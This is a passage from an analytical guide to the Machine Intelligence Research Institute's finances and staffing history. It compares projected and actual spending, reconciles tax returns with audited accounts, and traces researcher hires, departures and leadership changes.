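|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not in the review | Not in the review | $947,787 |
| 2015 | Not in the review | Not in the review | $1,652,563 |
| 2016 | Not in the review | Not in the review | $1,764,736 |
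| 2017 | $2–2.2 million, later $2.1–2.5 million | Just under $2.1 million | $2,123,167 |
| 2018 | $2.8 million, later about $3.5 million | Just over $3.75 million | $3,660,550 |
| 2019 | Up to $5.5 million | No review | $6,050,067 |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million (expected) | $7,715,556 |
| 2021 | $6–7.5 million | No review | $6,805,494 |

In 2017, MIRI spent less than its central estimate of $2.25 million, mainly because the researchers on its AAMLS agenda had moved to other projects. In 2018, it spent about $950,000 more than it had first projected, or about a third more.

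Bourgon presented the 2018 overrun mostly as a choice. MIRI had received far more than it expected in 2017 and had found useful ways to spend the money. The biggest share went to recruitment, including workshops for computer scientists. Nine research interns, who each stayed about two and a half months, added about $170,000 to the cost, and retraining grants added $54,000. MIRI also raised some staff salaries that were well below market rates.

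A new office in Berkeley cost about $300,000 more than planned. Bourgon wrote that few suitable spaces were available. The landlord of the best one wanted a tenant from November 2018, but MIRI could not move in until January, and the open layout needed rebuilding. Legal costs for staff visas were also higher than he had expected. So MIRI chose to spend much of the extra money, but it had also underestimated some costs. Even Bourgon's estimate of $3.5 million, made near the end of the year, was about $250,000 too low.

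Spending in 2020 exceeded the projected range. Bourgon attributed most of the spending above his central estimate of $6.8 million to moving staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Why the tax returns and audited accounts differ

The 2024 accounts are the easiest to reconcile. MIRI reported revenue of $1,534,913 and expenses of $6,508,701 on its tax return. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* lists revenue of $2,065,433 and expenses of $6,481,120 for 2024 in its comparison column.

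Two items explain almost all of the differences in revenue and expenses between MIRI's audited accounts and its Form 990. First, MIRI's investments rose in value by $558,102 while it still held them. Audited accounts include such unrealized gains in revenue, but a Form 990 does not. Second, MIRI paid $27,580 in investment fees, which the auditors subtracted from investment income and the Form 990 lists as an expense. The gain minus the fees matches the difference in revenue to within $2, and the fees match the difference in expenses to within $1. Both documents report the same net assets, meaning what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

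For 2018, the tax return and the audited accounts show the same expenses, about $90,000 less than the total in the review. Bourgon had warned readers about this difference. Accountants treat a renovation as an asset and spread its cost over several years, whereas he counted it as spending. The return supports his explanation. It implies that MIRI bought about $219,500 of property and equipment, including office improvements, but its expenses include only $82,198 of depreciation. Replacing the depreciation with the purchase cost brings expenses to about $3.8 million, slightly more than Bourgon's figure.

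Revenue for 2018 is harder to explain. The audited total, $4,919,510, is $788,889 lower than the one on the tax return, probably because of unrealized losses in a year when cryptocurrency prices fell. But unrealized losses are not contributions, so they cannot explain why contributions are roughly $400,000 higher on the return than in the review. MIRI may have credited a late or restricted grant to a different year in its own database, since money owed to MIRI rose by about $681,000 during the year and funds with donor restrictions rose by about $385,000. Bourgon warned that the figures might "vary slightly" from the audited ones, but this gap is larger than that.

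Pay categories can be misleading too. On ProPublica's page, executive compensation rose from $1.3 million in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2024. But other salaries fell by $1.6 million and total pay rose by only about 4%, so most of the increase reflects which staff MIRI put in each category rather than a huge raise for its leaders.

### The newest figures

The latest return on ProPublica's page, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), covers 2024 and reports net assets of $15,242,215. MIRI's chief financial officer signed it in November 2025. The auditors' report shows that MIRI could not freely use $6.1 million of those assets because of a time restriction, which ended in 2025. MIRI recorded only $3.4 million in contributions for 2022 to 2024, so much of the restricted money must have entered the accounts in 2021 or earlier.

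The audited accounts for 2025, dated 15 July 2026, show revenue of $4,582,028, expenses of $7,655,642 and net assets of $12,369,862. MIRI spent about $550,000 more than the $7.1 million it had estimated in December 2025. Outreach costs more than doubled to $3.8 million in the year Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, while research costs fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593, little more than the $350,309 MIRI spent on advertising. Investments earned $1.8 million, more than the $1.5 million from contributions other than grants.

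The amount raised in the fundraiser at the end of 2025 does not correspond exactly to that year's accounts. MIRI raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to add $1.6 million, for a total of $3,402,437. One sentence in the announcement gives the total as $3,409,437, which must be a mistake. In January 2026, MIRI's first count was just over $1.6 million from donors. The count rose as staff added pledges, employers' matching gifts and checks that donors had mailed before the end of December.

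Yet the audited accounts show only $2.3 million in contributions and grants for the whole of 2025. They therefore leave out at least $1.1 million of the fundraiser total, most likely because MIRI will record the matching grant in 2026. The 2026 accounts, which MIRI expects to publish in late 2027, should also include Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million and the anonymous $2.9 million.

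## How to trace hiring and departures

MIRI's tax returns are much less useful for tracing its staff than its money. Each return gives the total number of people employed during the year and names only board members, officers and the best-paid employees. For the rest, historians depend on MIRI's own announcements. MIRI named most of its new researchers and sometimes gave the size of the team, but its reviews almost never record departures.

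| Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2014 | 1 | Full-time technical researchers |
| Start of 2015 | 3 | Research team |
| March 2015 | 4 | Full-time technical researchers |
| End of 2015 | 6 | Core research team |
| March 2017 | 7 | Research fellows and assistant research fellows |
| December 2019 | 20 | Research staff, including one person on trial and one due to start in February 2020 |
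| About December 2019 | 30 | All staff |
| 2022 | 32 | Everyone employed at any time in the year |
| 2024 | 28 | Everyone employed at any time in the year |

### The research team, name by name

MIRI's only researcher at the start of 2014 must have been Yudkowsky. In the 2014 review, MIRI reported that Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015. Muehlhauser published the review later that March, so he included LaVictoire in his count of four researchers.

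Bourgon counted four hires in 2015: LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor (August), Andrew Critch (September) and Scott Garrabrant (December). His total rose from three researchers to six. Adding his four hires to Muehlhauser's four researchers gives eight, which is two too many, because it counts LaVictoire twice and includes Soares, who had stopped doing research to run MIRI.

The seven of March 2017 are probably the same six plus Ryan Carey, whom MIRI hired in September 2016 as an assistant research fellow. Bourgon compared assistant fellows, who had terms of one or two years, to postdocs, and research fellows, who had permanent posts, to university faculty.

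For 2017, MIRI named five new research staff: Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. There may have been others, because the word "including" comes before their names. For 2018, MIRI named Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell.

No review covers 2019, but two documents from that December fill most of the gap. In its fundraiser post, MIRI (2019) introduced Evan Hubinger, Jeremy Schlatter and Rafe Kennedy, along with Seraphina Nix, who would start in February. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reports five new research staff, with a sixth to come in February, so the fundraiser post leaves two of the year's hires unnamed.

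### "Researchers", "research staff" and "staff"

Part of the growth in MIRI's research headcount from seven to 20 comes from a wider definition. Until early 2017 MIRI mostly counted research fellows, who worked on mathematical problems. It then began projects that needed programmers, and it no longer required new hires to share its leaders' taste in research quite so closely. From then on it counted "research staff", which includes engineers.

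The figure of 30 comes from an EA Forum comment by Malo Bourgon. He probably wrote it in December 2019 or soon afterwards, because he cited that month's fundraiser post and still treated the year's spending as a forecast. A reader had divided $6 million by 18 staff and wondered why MIRI was spending about $333,000 per person. With 30 staff, the figure is $200,000 per person. If 19 or 20 of the 30 were research staff, the other ten or so worked in operations, communications and similar jobs.

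Two of MIRI's hiring figures are especially easy to confuse because both are eight. MIRI added eight research staff in the two years to December 2019. Bourgon also wrote that it had added eight staff in 2019 alone, but he was counting all kinds of jobs, and five of the eight were research staff.

Associates and interns need separate lists. Associates were mostly unpaid collaborators until MIRI made the position paid in 2015, and they remained based at other institutions. In the 2015 review, Bourgon named three interns in one section but referred to "two research interns" in another.

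### Targets and results

Muehlhauser conceded that the research program had grown less in 2014 than he had wanted. He blamed a shortage of staff to start new recruitment projects.

In mid-2015, MIRI set a goal of about ten core researchers. It had six by the end of the year, then slowed its hiring in the first half of 2016 so that the new people could settle in. In October 2016, Bourgon wrote on the EA Forum that MIRI planned to grow the team to 13 to 17 in the medium term, and that Demski and Mihály Bárász had already signed on. Five months later the team had seven members, and MIRI still expected to reach ten "in the next 3–4 months".

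The later reviews don't report whether it did, but on the wider count of research staff, it probably had by the end of 2017. In December 2019 MIRI counted 20 people on the team, including eight it had added in the previous two years and a ninth who was about to start. Subtracting those nine gives 11 at the end of 2017, or more if anyone left after that.

Bárász's case shows why an accepted offer is poor evidence of a hire. MIRI offered him a job in 2015 and reported that he planned to join later. He had signed on by October 2016, but he is not among the five people MIRI named as hires in 2017. A historian needs a later document to confirm that he started.

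In mid-2015 MIRI also set a goal of hiring one or two type theorists, specialists in a branch of logic used in programming languages and proof checkers. It advertised the job, gave some of the work to an intern, and in March 2017 put off the hire for at least six months. The 2017 and 2018 reviews do not mention the goal. MIRI recorded a smaller failure in a footnote to the 2016 review. It had won $75,000 for a project with Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, but could not fill the postdoctoral position in time, and the project was canceled.

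The best-documented target dates from the end of 2017, when MIRI said it wanted "around ten new research staff over the next two years". By late May 2019 it had added three. Bourgon then forecast six to eight by December, although he thought nine or ten quite possible. The final number was eight, which was close to the goal and within Bourgon's forecast, and Nix was due to follow two months after the deadline. If the eight included the person on a six-month trial, only seven had settled jobs.

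MIRI then planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It published no review late enough to report the result, but the team almost certainly did not grow by that much. MIRI had 30 staff of all kinds around the end of 2019, and its tax return for 2022 lists only 32, including people who worked there for only part of the year.

### How MIRI found researchers

Muehlhauser thought of recruitment as a funnel, in which MIRI would find promising people, help them develop and then hire some of them. The names in successive reviews show that this could take years. Eight researchers visited MIRI in 2014. Three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen, did paid research as associates in 2015. Garrabrant joined full-time that December, and the other two in 2017. Eisenstat first appears in the 2015 review, for disproving two versions of a conjecture by Garrabrant, and MIRI hired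 him two years later. The results reported after a program's first year therefore understate what it eventually produced.

They can also credit one program for another's work. In the summer of 2015, MIRI hosted six workshops and sponsored a three-week fellowship program. Bourgon wrote that these events "directly resulted" in job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász, but Garrabrant had been a visitor the year before.

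MIRI also supported MIRIx, a network of local groups where mathematicians and computer scientists studied MIRI's research problems. By March 2015 it had 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop. MIRI hired one participant, James Cook, as a contractor to help run the network, but the reviews do not attribute the hiring of any full-time researcher to MIRIx.

Applications to MIRI's summer fellowships rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. These figures measure demand, but MIRI did not report how many fellows it later hired. It also ran trials for software engineers in the summer of 2017, which led to one hire.

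From 2018 the main hiring route was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of free workshops for programmers that combined talks on the dangers of AI with lessons in reasoning. MIRI ran eight that year. One participant joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten had "good prospects" of joining within a year. MIRI did not give the total number of participants, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

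The estimate of ten was too optimistic, at least for the first nine months. Bourgon published it in late May 2019, and between then and February 2020 MIRI made at most six known research hires, some of whom may not have attended a 2018 workshop. Even so, MIRI wrote in December 2019 that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshop series. It had run eight more workshops that year and planned ten for 2020.

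MIRI also recruited through internships. Of its nine research interns in 2018, it wanted to hire three and had made formal offers to two by May 2019. Hubinger, whom MIRI hired in 2019, had been a MIRI intern. The fundraiser post that introduced him mentions his internship at OpenAI but not the one at MIRI, so readers also need the footnotes of the 2018 review to see the connection.

Almost all of this evidence comes from MIRI itself. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) links to an applicant's account by the logician Arthur Milchior, who had been through both the workshop and the application process. It also links to a follow-up discussion with staff.

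### Changes of leadership

Soares took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, a little over a year after joining as a researcher. Bourgon came to MIRI in 2012, worked as a program management analyst, and became chief operating officer and second-in-command in 2016. He first mentioned this in a footnote to the review of 2015, which he published in July 2016, so a careless reader could date the promotion to 2015.

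Bourgon succeeded Soares as head of MIRI in 2023. *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* was online by 25 November of that year, when a reader linked to it. The job stayed the same, but its title changed from executive director to chief executive because MIRI prefers to reserve the word "director" for board members, and Bourgon was not on the board. Soares kept his board seat and became president. He wrote that Bourgon had already been running MIRI day to day for many years, and that morale had been low.

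### Departures

MIRI mentioned the largest departure of 2017 only to explain why it had spent less than planned. The researchers on its AAMLS agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms". They had almost certainly left the payroll, because a transfer to other projects within MIRI would not have reduced spending. MIRI did not name them or say how many there were.

According to the 2016 review, Taylor led the agenda and MIRI had hired Carey to support her, so they are the most likely candidates. Both also appear as research authors in the 2017 review, but a name in a list of results doesn't prove that the person still worked at MIRI or had worked there all year.

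MIRI was more open about departures in its post on 2020. It had lost hope in its main private research, and some of the staff on it were "departing MIRI for different work" because the new direction suited them less well. But the post was no more specific, naming neither the staff who were leaving nor those who stayed.

Archived copies of the staff page can help show who left. The reviews of 2017 and 2018 and the 2019 fundraiser post together name 12 new research staff. Of these, only Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski appear in a December 2024 copy of MIRI's *Our Team* page, and all three worked on the theory of reasoning and agency. This fits the closure of the more engineering-heavy projects. The other nine may not all have left, because MIRI calls the list "non-exhaustive".

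The page may also list people who have already left. In a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader wished "the new Agent Foundations team the best" and then wished MIRI well too, which suggests that the group had become separate. Six months later, the page still listed Garrabrant and his colleagues as research staff, and around that time a MIRI employee acknowledged that it was out of date.

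Comparing several copies of the page from different dates is safer. If a name is on one copy and missing from the next, the person probably left between the two dates, or MIRI updated the page late. Former employees' websites and public posts can supply the month. These are good evidence of when someone worked at MIRI and on what, but weaker evidence of why a colleague left.

### Headcounts since 2020

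The most recent staff totals come from tax returns. Intellispect, a website that republishes tax data, lists 32 employees "as of" December 2022, and MIRI reported 28 for 2024. Employers report the number of people who received a wage statement for the year, so the 2022 figure is probably not a count of who worked there that December. If one person leaves in March and a replacement starts in April, the total includes both. It excludes contractors.

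The totals are similar, but the people who worked there changed a lot. In its December 2024 update, MIRI said it had spent the year hiring and training new staff and planned to add more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025. The newsletters of April, May, June and September 2024 introduce many of the new people. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) advertised for between two and eight more communications staff within three months, a range too wide to serve as a target.

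Some newer staff trained elsewhere. The researcher Aaron Scher began independent alignment research in the summer of 2023 with MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and later managed teams in a similar program, according to a May 2026 copy of the website of MIRI's technical governance team. Lisa Thiergart, listed as research manager on the 2024 staff page, had also spent eight months at MATS.

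For the years before the reviews, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has dated entries for staff, such as Christian Rovner's appointment as volunteer coordinator in September 2002. Its footnotes are better to cite than the timeline itself, which is a secondary source and uses the name MIRI for years when the organization was still the Singularity Institute.
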